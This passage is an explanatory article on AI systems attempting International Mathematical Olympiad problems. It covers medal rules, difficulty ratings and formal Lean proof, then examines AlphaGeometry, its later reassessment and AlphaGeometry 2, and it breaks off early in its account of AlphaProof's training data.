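# AI at the mathematical olympiad, from AlphaGeometry (2024) to the gold-medal scores of 2025

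## The contest, the two kinds of proof, and what would count as a jump

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the yearly world championship in mathematics for school students. Seven countries took part in the first one, in Romania in 1959, and 117 took part in 2026. Since 2019, AI researchers have treated its problems as a test of mathematical reasoning. Between January 2024 and July 2025, their systems went from solving only olympiad geometry problems to earning a silver-medal score and then a gold-medal score. To judge how large those steps were, it helps to know what the contest requires and how it awards medals.

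### Six problems, 42 points

Each country may send up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. The IMO's *Regulations* allow only writing and drawing instruments, so contestants can't use calculators, tables or books. The IMO says the problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Some ask for a proof of a given statement. Others ask for a number or a formula, but these also need a proof. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks AI progress, a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point out of 7.

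Each team's leaders and a group of coordinators, whom the host country recruits from around the world, read the scripts separately. Both use a marking scheme that the Jury (the assembled team leaders) has approved, and they then agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7 for each problem. Scores in the middle of that range are uncommon. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists 36 scores for the British team, one per problem for each of the six contestants. Twenty-one were 7s, thirteen were 0s or 1s, and the other two were a 3 and a 6. Other teams earn somewhat more partial credit, but contestants usually either solve a problem or get almost nothing for it.

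Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, so the planned order from easiest to hardest is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Actual difficulty follows this order only roughly. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), one team scored 42 of 42 possible points on Problem 1 and 40 on Problem 4, but 10 on Problem 3 and 16 on Problem 6. It scored only 24 on Problem 2 and 37 on Problem 5, although Problem 2 was meant to be easier.

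### Why the line for gold moves

The Jury decides on medals after marking is complete. No more than about half the contestants should receive one, unless two thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that limit, and gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. If exactly half the contestants won medals in that ratio, about 8% would receive gold, 17% silver and 25% bronze. The actual shares vary a little, and in 2025 72 of the 630 contestants (11%) won gold.

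The rule fixes the number of medals but not the scores needed to win them. When a paper is hard, marks fall, and so does the gold cutoff, the lowest score that earns gold. The IMO's *Results* give a cutoff of 24 in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025; in 1987 it was 42, a perfect score. The 2025 cutoff was equivalent to five complete solutions. In 2026 the cutoff was 29 again, and one British contestant won gold with exactly that score, from four complete solutions and one point in total on the other two problems.

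The Jury also has some discretion over the medal cutoffs. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, Joseph Myers (2026) compared the Jury's past decisions with seven mechanical rules for applying the 1:2:3 ratio. In 2024 the Jury gave 58 golds, while three of the rules would have set the cutoff above 29 and given 46. Since 2015 the Jury has voted on charts of medal numbers with the scores hidden, to make it harder for leaders to vote for their own students.

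None of this matters much for human contestants, who all sit the same paper, but it does for AI systems. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for machines because people and AI systems find different problems hard, while the cutoff depends only on human scores. If a year's problems are hard for the contestants but easy for AI systems, the cutoff will be low and the AI scores high. The number of problems a system solved, and which ones, is therefore better evidence than the colour of its medal.

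A gold medallist is a teenager with unusual talent and a great deal of practice. Contestants train "sometimes for thousands of hours", according to Google DeepMind (2024), and two of the American gold medallists in MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026) were 16 and 18. Each country can send at most six contestants, whatever its population, so the medallists aren't simply the best few dozen young mathematicians alive. Some later become research mathematicians, and Epoch AI counts IMO medallists among at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the discipline's highest honour. In the same article, Epoch AI says that a competent mathematics undergraduate can routinely solve Problems 1 and 4, while Problems 3 and 6 are sometimes hard for professionals.

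### A scale of difficulty, and its author's doubts

If cutoffs change with the paper, comparing papers requires another measure. Most discussions of AI results use the ratings of one person, Evan Chen, who teaches olympiad students. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problems in steps of 5, nominally from 0 to 60 but in practice from 0 to about 50. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that would be suitable for the IMO. A 25 fits comfortably in a medium slot, and a 35 is the hardest that should appear there. At 40, no country should expect full marks from its whole team, and at 45, usually only a handful of students succeed. A rating of 50 is for the hardest problems the contest has ever set.

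| Year | Gold cutoff | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 2020 | 31 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| 2021 | 24 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 2022 | 34 | 10 | 15 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2023 | 32 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| 2024 | 29 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 |

The ratings and the cutoffs are loosely related. In 2021, Problem 2, nominally a medium problem, was rated 45, and gold required only 24 points. In 2022, Problem 2 was rated 15, and gold required 34.

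Chen insists that the ratings are personal opinion, and has good reasons for not simply using average marks instead. Problems 2 and 3 of 2017 both have a rating of 40, yet contestants averaged 2.304 points on the first and 0.042 on the second. Chen's explanation is that a generous marking scheme inflated the marks for Problem 2, which also ate the time that students needed for Problem 3. By January 2024 Chen (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, was advising stronger students to stop using the scale, because arguments about whether a problem deserved 10 or 30 had become bound up with their egos. (In the comments Chen still accepted it as a rough filter for choosing practice problems.)

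The ratings can show that one year's paper was harder for people than another's, but they are a much weaker guide to what will be hard for a program. The scale assumes a well-trained student with four and a half hours. It also counts tedious detail as difficulty, so a problem that needs a long but routine calculation can earn a high rating even though it may be easy for a computer.

### The same proof twice

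The AI systems that have attempted IMO problems differ most in the kind of proof they write. A simple example, far below olympiad level, is the statement that the sum of two even integers is even. A natural-language proof, the kind contestants write, could go as follows.

> Let *m* and *n* be even. Then *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some integers *a* and *b*, so *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is even.

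A formal proof is a text in a computer language whose every step a program can check. Here is the same argument in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a : ℤ, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : ℤ, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : ℤ, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

The statement is everything before the word `by`, with ℤ standing for the integers and ∃ for "there exists". The lines after it are tactics, commands that simplify the current goal until no goal remains. The two `obtain` lines name the halves of *m* and *n* as *a* and *b*. The line `use a + b` supplies *a* + *b* as the required number *c*, `rw` substitutes 2*a* and 2*b* for *m* and *n*, and `ring` checks the remaining algebra. If any line failed, Lean would reject the proof.

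That automatic verdict is the main attraction of formal proof for machine learning. A program can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that pass, much as a program can learn Go by playing and seeing who won, and no mathematician has to read anything. But Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, pointed to two ways in which proving is harder for a program to learn than Go. First, a Go player chooses from a finite number of moves, whereas a prover has to invent terms, such as the `a + b` above, from infinitely many candidates. Second, a prover has no opponent. A weak Go program can play against itself and always have an opponent of its own strength, but a program that finds a theorem too hard has no easier version automatically available to practise on.

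Formal systems also have practical drawbacks. Formal libraries contain few olympiad problems, and *mathlib*, Lean's main library, grew out of other kinds of mathematics. In November 2024, *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) was still adding to the public supply of complete Lean proofs of past IMO problems. A person or program must also translate each new problem into Lean before work can start. Problems of the form "find all numbers such that..." are hard to translate because a formal answer might just restate the condition and be technically correct. Johan Commelin wrote in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive in September 2020 that much discussion of how to state such problems had produced no satisfactory answer.

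Natural-language proof reverses most of these strengths and weaknesses. Language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary text, including mathematics, and can read the problem exactly as contestants do. But their proofs are hard to check. A prose proof with a gap can look just like a sound one until a competent reader works through it, which is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, therefore relied heavily on problems with short final answers that a program could compare with a key. Epoch AI noted shortly before the 2025 contest that this had made language models good at reaching answers but left them much weaker at writing the full proofs that the IMO marks.

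### Provers before 2024

The formal route came first. On 7 September 2019, in *IMO Grand Challenge*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2019) announced to other Lean users a project he had joined, which aimed to build an AI that could win a gold medal. To avoid disputes over marking, the IMO Grand Challenge proposed that the system receive each problem in Lean and return a proof in Lean that the core of the Lean program could check within ten minutes. Nobody was close to winning gold this way. When Quanta Magazine asked de Moura in 2020 how Lean would do at that year's contest, he answered, "we'd probably get a zero".

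The first notable result came in February 2022, when OpenAI presented the prover that Polu and colleagues had built. At each step a language model with 774 million parameters, small even then, took the current goal in Lean and suggested tactics. A search procedure tried them, favouring goals that seemed to have short proofs. The prover had no opponent to train against, so the researchers gave it a collection of problem statements, without proofs, that ran from easy to hard. At first it could prove only a few. The researchers retrained the model on the proofs it found, ran it again on the problems, and repeated the cycle. With the same amount of computing, this worked far better than searching longer with an unchanged model. After eight rounds the prover solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems written in formal languages, up from a previous best of 29.3%.

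Among its successes, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) listed two problems adapted from the IMO. Both were inequalities. One asks for a proof that, for all real numbers *a*, *b* and *c*,

(*a*² + *ab* + *b*²)(*b*² + *bc* + *c*²)(*c*² + *ca* + *a*²) ≥ (*ab* + *bc* + *ca*)³.

*OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* explains that both proofs ended with a call to `nlinarith`, an existing Lean tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, and that the model's contribution was to supply the right arguments for it. Finding those arguments takes some insight, but inequalities suit this method unusually well. OpenAI described the prover as "still very far from best-student performance". In November of that year, Meta AI (2022) reported that its own Lean prover had proved an IMO problem that came down to checking a finite number of cases. These were single problems picked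 from decades of past papers, and no system had yet come close to a medal score on a whole new paper.

### Measuring a jump

Whether what followed was abrupt is partly a matter of definition, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has supplied a usable one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have led one to expect, and measures it in years:

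**size of the discontinuity = (new value − value predicted by the earlier trend) ÷ yearly progress on that trend**

The worked example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts from a record of 600 units that had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new device reaches 800. At the old rate, the record would have been 610. The extra 190 units equal 95 years of progress at that rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of ten years or more as substantial and one of a hundred or more as large. It also asks whether the new point departs clearly from a well-established trend, since an erratic series will produce apparent jumps by chance.

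The formula needs an earlier trend, so AI Impacts excludes any point with fewer than two earlier ones, the minimum for calculating a rate of progress. Even with a long series, the shape of the trend is partly a matter of judgement. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

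It also needs a measure that stays the same from the first point to the last, or the subtraction is meaningless. The result can depend on which measure is chosen. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence of a jump in energy per dollar. Computer chess has a long record and a steady measure. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating on one standard list never jumped by more than ten years' progress, although programs overtook every human player during that time.

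## AlphaGeometry: a system for geometry alone, January 2024

On 17 January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems about points, lines and circles in the plane. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that it had solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from past IMOs. By then, provers built on language models had solved about ten adapted IMO problems, all in algebra and number theory.

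AlphaGeometry combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules to a figure and derives every fact it can. If the statement to be proved isn't among those facts, the language model adds a new object to the figure, usually a point, and the engine runs again on the larger figure.

### A language with nine kinds of statement

Lean's library had gaps in basic notions such as incircles and congruence. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), which describes DeepMind's later Lean prover AlphaProof, those gaps made it impractical even to state many olympiad geometry problems in Lean.

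Trinh and colleagues instead adapted a small language from interactive geometry software. It has nine kinds of statement. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists them in full. Seven express that two segments are equal, two lines are perpendicular, two lines are parallel, three points lie on a line, four points lie on a circle, two angles are equal, or two ratios are equal. The other two give an angle or a ratio a fixed value. For example, to state the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the figure is written as `triangle a b c; a b = a c`, a triangle in which *AB* = *AC*. After a question mark comes the goal, `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between *BA* and *BC* equals the angle between *CB* and *CA*.

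The language is easy for a program to handle because it is so limited. It cannot express an inequality, a point that moves along a line, or a figure with *n* points. Each new point must be the intersection of at most two lines or circles, so that a program can draw the figure step by step. Trinh and colleagues could express 75% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, not counting those that mix geometry with combinatorics, but a person had to translate each one.

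### The deduction engine

Part of the engine is a list of rules of the form "if X, then Y", an approach that dates from 2000. One rule is that the line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side. The engine tries each rule on every suitable set of points in the figure and adds the conclusions to its list of known facts.

Rules of this kind cope badly with "angle chasing", the long chains of sums and differences that fill most olympiad geometry proofs. Trinh and colleagues therefore added an algebraic component. It assigns each line a number *s*, the angle between that line and the horizontal, so that ∠*ABC* = ∠*XYZ* becomes

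*s*(*AB*) − *s*(*BC*) = *s*(*XY*) − *s*(*YZ*).

Taking logarithms of lengths puts ratios in the same form, since *AB* : *CD* = *EF* : *GH* means that log *AB* − log *CD* = log *EF* − log *GH*. The component treats distances between points on a line in a similar way. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can then find what follows from these equations. For example, the engine might have *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. The first rearranges to *a* + *c* = 2*b* and the second to *a* + *c* = 2*d*, so *b* = *d*, a new fact that the rules can use.

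The rules and the algebra alternate until neither produces anything new, usually within a few seconds to a few minutes on ordinary processors. This is fast because the algebra handles only linear equations, but Pythagoras' theorem adds squares of lengths, so it is linear neither in lengths nor in their logarithms. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the engine in *Newclid* and pointed out that the original could not use the theorem at all, which they thought inconceivable for a human contestant at this level.

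### Adding a midpoint

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the system with the isosceles triangle above. The engine starts with *AB* = *AC* and runs out of deductions before reaching the goal. The language model then proposes constructing *D*, the midpoint of *BC*, which allows a short proof.

1. *D* is the midpoint of *BC*, so *BD* = *DC*.
2. *AB* = *AC* by assumption, and the triangles *ABD* and *ACD* share the side *AD*. Their three sides match, so they are congruent.
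3. Therefore ∠*ABD* = ∠*ACD*.
4. *B*, *D* and *C* lie on one line, so these are the angles ∠*ABC* and ∠*ACB* of the original triangle.

Each step is routine once *D* exists. The hard part is thinking of *D*, which the problem doesn't mention, among infinitely many possible points. This is the geometric version of the problem that Polu and colleagues had met in Lean, where a prover has to invent terms. Since the 1950s, programmers had dealt with it by writing rules of thumb, and the best-known collection had 18 of them. One rule extends *AO* beyond *O* by its own length when *OA* and *OB* are equal and perpendicular.

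AlphaGeometry's language model replaced the rules of thumb. It had 151 million parameters, about a fifth as many as OpenAI's 2022 prover. Its vocabulary had just 757 tokens because its training text was all geometry. Given the problem and any constructions so far, the model wrote the next construction. A bad suggestion wasted time but couldn't by itself make a proof wrong, since the engine had to derive every later step.

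Because most suggestions are bad, the system tries a great many. For each figure, the model writes 32 possible constructions, and the engine tries each one. If none leads to the goal, the search keeps the 512 figures whose constructions the model rated most probable and repeats the process, up to 16 times. The language model ran on four graphics processors per problem, and the engine used a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors shared across all 30 problems. Problem 3 of 2015, one of the hardest that AlphaGeometry solved, took three added points, and its proof has 109 steps according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGeometry* announcement.

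### A hundred million theorems from random figures

A model needs examples to learn how to add useful points, but hardly any human geometry proofs exist in a form a program can read. Trinh and colleagues therefore generated their own examples, without using any human proofs or problems.

A program first drew nearly a billion random figures, adding one object at a time so that no figure could contain a contradiction. The engine then derived everything that followed from each figure. For every derived fact, a traceback procedure worked backwards through the deductions to find the smallest set of starting assumptions needed to prove it. Those assumptions, the fact and the steps between them made up a theorem and its proof.

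So far this yields only theorems that the engine can already prove. To produce auxiliary constructions, the program looked for objects that the proof needed but the statement didn't. Suppose a random figure contains a triangle with *AB* = *AC* and the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The engine deduces that the base angles are equal, and the traceback shows that the proof used *D*. But *D* isn't needed to draw the triangle or state the conclusion, so the program deletes it from the problem and puts it at the start of the proof as a construction. The result is a machine-made example of a proof that adds a midpoint. To weed out points that only seemed necessary, the program also deleted different subsets of the added points and reran the engine to see whether the proof still worked.

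The researchers generated about 500 million proofs in 72 hours on 100,000 processors. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million included at least one auxiliary construction. They trained the model first on all 100 million and then on the 9 million alone.

Most of these theorems were much simpler than olympiad problems. Only about 0.05% had proofs longer than AlphaGeometry's average on the IMO test, although the longest ran to 247 steps. None of the test's 30 problems turned up among them, which makes it unlikely that AlphaGeometry was recalling answers. (The researchers did find nearly 20 problems from an older collection of textbook exercises and well-known theorems.)

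### The 30-problem test

The test consisted of 30 problems, drawn from the IMO problems of 2000 to 2022 that could be expressed in AlphaGeometry's language. Sicca and colleagues count only 27 different problems, because Trinh and colleagues had split three of them in two. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30, and the best earlier method solved 10.

| Method | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs in prose | 0 |
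| Gröbner bases (algebraic) | 4 |
| The rules from 2000, without the new algebra | 7 |
| Wu's method (algebraic), as first reported | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine, without a language model | 14 |
| The engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine with hand-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first stage of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the second stage of training | 23 |
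| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems, seven of them thanks to the new algebra, and the small specialised language model added 11, for a total of 25. In its place, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, added only one, so general knowledge of mathematics was little help in choosing constructions. Hand-written rules added four, with 250 processors working on each problem for an hour and a half.

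On a larger set of 231 mostly easier geometry problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, compared with 92.2% for the engine with hand-written rules. Sicca and colleagues argue that this set is more representative and that the language model's contribution therefore shrinks from about 23 percentage points on the 30-problem test to 6.5. They are right to be cautious about such a small test, but the larger set left little room for improvement, since the hand-written rules failed on only about 18 problems. AlphaGeometry failed on about three.

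Trinh and colleagues call their comparison with human contestants approximate. On these problems, the average gold medallist scored the equivalent of 25.9, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average contestant 15.2. They divided contestants' marks by seven, so 4 out of 7 counted as 0.57 of a problem, while AlphaGeometry got either 1 or 0. Contestants also read the problems in ordinary language, had two other problems to solve on the same day, and had no computer.

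AlphaGeometry's proofs were readable. The coach of the American team recommended full marks for its solutions to both geometry problems of 2000 and both of 2015. Those 14 points out of 42 would have been enough for a bronze medal in each year. Evan Chen, who wrote the MOHS ratings, praised the proofs for using angles and similar triangles "just as students do" instead of pages of algebra. The translated version of Problem 1 of 2004 placed a point *O* at the midpoint of a side. The traceback showed that AlphaGeometry's proof never used this condition, so the conclusion held for a more general figure.

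Later readers found faults in AlphaGeometry's proofs. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that step 9 of the solution to Problem 1 of 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. They put AlphaGeometry's score at 24. Sicca and colleagues found that the solution to Problem 2 of 2009 introduces a point where two circles meet without specifying which of the two intersections it is, and that two of its steps are false for one of them. They also found that the engine used undocumented rules. A formal proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it, and AlphaGeometry's checker was new and complicated, without the small, well-tested core that Lean has.

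### An old method, run again

The claim that AlphaGeometry had more than doubled the previous record relied on a score of 10 for Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. The claim held for less than three months, until another group reran the method in April 2024.

Wu's method ignores constructions and turns a geometry problem into algebra. Take the isosceles triangle once more, with *B* at (0, 0), *C* at (*c*, 0) and *A* at (*x*, *y*). The assumption *AB* = *AC* becomes *x*² + *y*² = (*x* − *c*)² + *y*², which simplifies to

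*c*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0.

The base angles are equal if their tangents are, that is, if *y*/*x* = *y*/(*c* − *x*), which simplifies to

*y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0.

Multiplying the left side of the conclusion by *c* gives the same expression as multiplying the left side of the assumption by *y*. So whenever the assumption holds and *c* isn't zero, the conclusion holds too. The condition that *c* isn't zero means that *B* and *C* are different points, and the method produces such conditions automatically. It doesn't need a midpoint. For an olympiad problem the polynomials are far larger, but the procedure is the same, a kind of long division that ends with remainder zero if the theorem is true. The method can in principle settle any problem whose assumptions and conclusion are polynomial equations, but a computer may run out of memory first, and the proofs are tedious to read.

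Trinh and colleagues had run an existing implementation of Wu's method with a limit of 48 hours per problem. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems by hand for another program and ran it on a laptop. The program solved 15 of the 30 problems, although four couldn't be expressed in it. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each. On the problems it didn't solve, the laptop usually ran out of memory within five minutes.

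Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so together they solved 27 of 30, more than the average gold medallist. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, solved 21 on the same laptop. Sinha and colleagues call this last combination classical, but the algebraic half of the engine was new in January 2024, so the fair measure of what older methods could do is the 15 problems that Wu's method solved alone.

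That reduces the advance from 15 problems to 10, or 9 without the faulty proof. A later experiment by Duan and colleagues raises doubts about how much of the advance came from the language model. Their engine, about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, solved 15 of the 30 problems by itself. When they let it add points at random, it solved 25, on a machine with 64 processor cores and no neural network. It solved 28 when they favored points that numerical calculation showed to lie on an extra line or circle.

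The result from Duan and colleagues shows that a score of 25 on this test didn't require anything like a mathematician's insight into where to put a point. They got it nearly two years after AlphaGeometry, knowing what a good engine needed, so it isn't evidence that anyone could easily have done the same in 2023. It also doesn't show that the language model was useless, since good suggestions matter more when a slower engine takes longer to test each one. The test was also fairly easy. Users of a Chinese olympiad platform rated its problems 2.85 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. On 409 problems with an average rating of 3.47, AlphaGeometry with a reduced search solved 43%, random points about 50% and the improved method 64%. AlphaGeometry solved two of the 43 problems rated between 5 and 6.

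So part of the apparent leap came from underestimating the starting point. This test can't be used to calculate how many years of progress the rest represents, because Trinh and colleagues compiled it for AlphaGeometry and no series of earlier scores exists. There are only hints that capable methods already existed. Sinha and colleagues mention a master's thesis by Peter Novotný, who used Gröbner bases to prove 11 of the 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003, after adding some conditions by hand.

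### AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind's next version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO as part of the system that reached a silver-medal score. Chervonyi and colleagues changed almost every component of the original.

AlphaGeometry's language for stating problems could express only 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry 2 can also handle questions that ask for an angle or a ratio, linear equations involving several angles or lengths, and points that move along a line or circle. It also accepts figures that can't be drawn one step at a time, using a separate program to search numerically for suitable coordinates. These additions raised coverage to 88%. The language still could not express solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or figures with an arbitrary number of points.

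The new engine can give one point two names, which allows a type of proof that people often use. Suppose that lines *a* and *b* meet at *X*, and the goal is to prove that *X* lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to let *X*′ be a point where *a* meets the circle and prove that *X*′ lies on *b*. Then *X* and *X*′ both lie on the two lines, so they are the same point, and *X* is on the circle. The original engine required all points to be different, so it couldn't produce this kind of proof. The new engine was also over 300 times faster. On 25 IMO problems that need auxiliary constructions, the average time to make every possible deduction fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

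A faster generator produced about 300 million training theorems from larger random figures. Half of them had auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. The language models were now based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model family. Before proposing a construction, the model received a list of what the engine had already proved, what else would follow if the goal were true, and what appeared true from measuring the diagram.

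AlphaGeometry 2 also explored several trees of possibilities at once, where AlphaGeometry had explored only one. Some trees were deep and narrow, others shallow and wide, and different models chose the constructions. Whenever the engine proved a fact about the original figure in one tree, it stored that fact for use in all the others.

Chervonyi and colleagues measured the result on all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, some of which they split to make 50.

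| System or group | 30-problem test | 50-problem test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, a general language model | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 with the original's set-up | 28 | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |

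The solve rate rose from 54% to 84%, slightly above that of the average gold medallist. The 50-problem test is better for comparing a system with medallists because it also counts problems that the system can't express. The original AlphaGeometry, which was "approaching" gold on its own test, scored well below the average silver medallist on this one.

Much of the improvement came from expanding the language, which raised the number of expressible problems from 33 of 50 (66%) to 44 (88%). AlphaGeometry 2 solved all but two of those 44, so at least nine of its 15 additional solutions were to problems the original couldn't attempt.

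Speed and search accounted for much of the rest. The system solved two of the 26 problems that needed constructions when the model could make only its single most likely suggestion, and nine when it could make 32 varied suggestions without a search tree. With the search, a model trained for only 250 steps was enough to solve 27 of the 50 problems, as many as the original AlphaGeometry had solved. This fits well with what Duan and colleagues later found about random points.

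The two failures, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, require techniques such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines, and the engine had no rules for these techniques. On 30 of the hardest problems that experts had proposed for past IMOs but the contest never used, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20. Translation was only partly automatic, with Gemini correctly translating 33 of the 44 expressible problems.

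By December 2025, the record on the 50-problem test had risen to 44. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) reached that score in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, with a language model that could propose intermediate claims as well as constructions and send each to an engine, up to 200 times per attempt. They trained it on about 13,000 examples, compared with 300 million for AlphaGeometry 2.

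### What geometry alone could not show

An IMO usually has two geometry problems out of six, so a perfect geometry program would score 14 points. The gold cutoff was 24 even in 2021, when it was unusually low. Even a perfect version of AlphaGeometry could not have earned a gold-medal score in any recent year.

Geometry was also an unusually favourable place to start. In DeepMind's announcement, the Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu, a former IMO gold medallist, compared it to chess because there are "a rather small number of sensible moves at every step". Decades before Wu's method, the logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a mechanical procedure could in principle settle any statement in elementary Euclidean geometry, whereas no such procedure can exist for number theory as a whole. Success in geometry was therefore weak evidence about the other two thirds of the contest, where a program might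 need many more kinds of idea.

Trinh and colleagues hoped to extend their approach to other fields. They wrote that each field would need a formal version of its objects, a way to generate random assumptions, an engine that derives consequences quickly, and a traceback procedure for that engine. Geometry already had most of these after decades of work on rules and software. They wrote that combinatorics had only rudimentary formal definitions, and that building a strong engine for any new field would take deep expertise in it.

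## AlphaProof and the silver-medal score of July 2024

Trinh and colleagues had expected each new field of mathematics to need its own formal language and deduction engine. AlphaProof needs neither, because it writes proofs in Lean, whose library already covers many fields. It trained on competition problems instead of random theorems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* announced on 25 July 2024 that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points on that month's IMO paper, one point below the gold cutoff. The company published the method only in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

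### Proof as a game

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaProof, the board position is the current state of a Lean proof (the known facts and the remaining goals), and a move is a tactic, such as `ring` or `use a + b` in the example about even numbers. Lean carries out the tactic and returns a new state or an error, and AlphaProof wins when no goals remain.

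Some games are very short. Problem 2 of 2020 supposes that *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1, and asks for a proof that

(*a* + 2*b* + 3*c* + 4*d*) *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ < 1.

The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* includes AlphaProof's proof. It first uses a library theorem, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, to show that *a*ᵃ*b*ᵇ*c*ᶜ*d*ᵈ is at most *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*², which removes the variable exponents. It then calls the tactic `nlinarith` with the cubes of *a* − *b*, *b* − *c*, *c* − *d* and 1 − *a* as hints. The same tactic had finished both of the IMO inequalities that OpenAI's prover solved in 2022. AlphaProof chose the theorem and the hints, and Lean's existing automation completed the proof. Chen rated the problem 25, which is solidly medium difficulty.

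A neural network with 3 billion parameters, about four times as many as OpenAI's prover had, proposes tactics for a given proof state and estimates how promising that state is. Google DeepMind first trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on 300,000 examples from mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic that came next.

A tree search uses both the suggestions and the estimates. From the opening state, it samples six tactics and runs them in Lean. Each tactic that works leads to a new state from which the search can continue. The search keeps returning to the most promising branches, but also tries some it has hardly explored, and it uses results from later states to revise its estimates of earlier ones. AlphaProof handles the infinite choice of moves by considering only tactics sampled by its network, and it samples more of them at states the search visits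 often.

In a proof, unlike in Go, one tactic can also split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. A proof by induction, for example, needs a starting case and a step from each case to the next. The search then passes back the result for the hardest part, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), a set of notes on a post by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser. An easy starting case therefore can't make an attempt look good if the step between cases is hopeless.

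It is uncertain whether AlphaProof needed such an elaborate search. Eric Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, presented the system to other Lean users on the day of the announcement. In the discussion, one of them quoted Stanislas Polu, whose prover at OpenAI had relied on a simpler cycle of finding proofs and retraining on them. Polu had tried hard to get more out of AlphaZero-style search but had never convinced himself that it was better.

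### Eighty million practice problems

A prover can't train by playing against itself as a Go program can, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems in Lean. Google DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary prose and trained a version of Gemini to translate each one in many different ways. This step, called autoformalization, produced 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia (2025).

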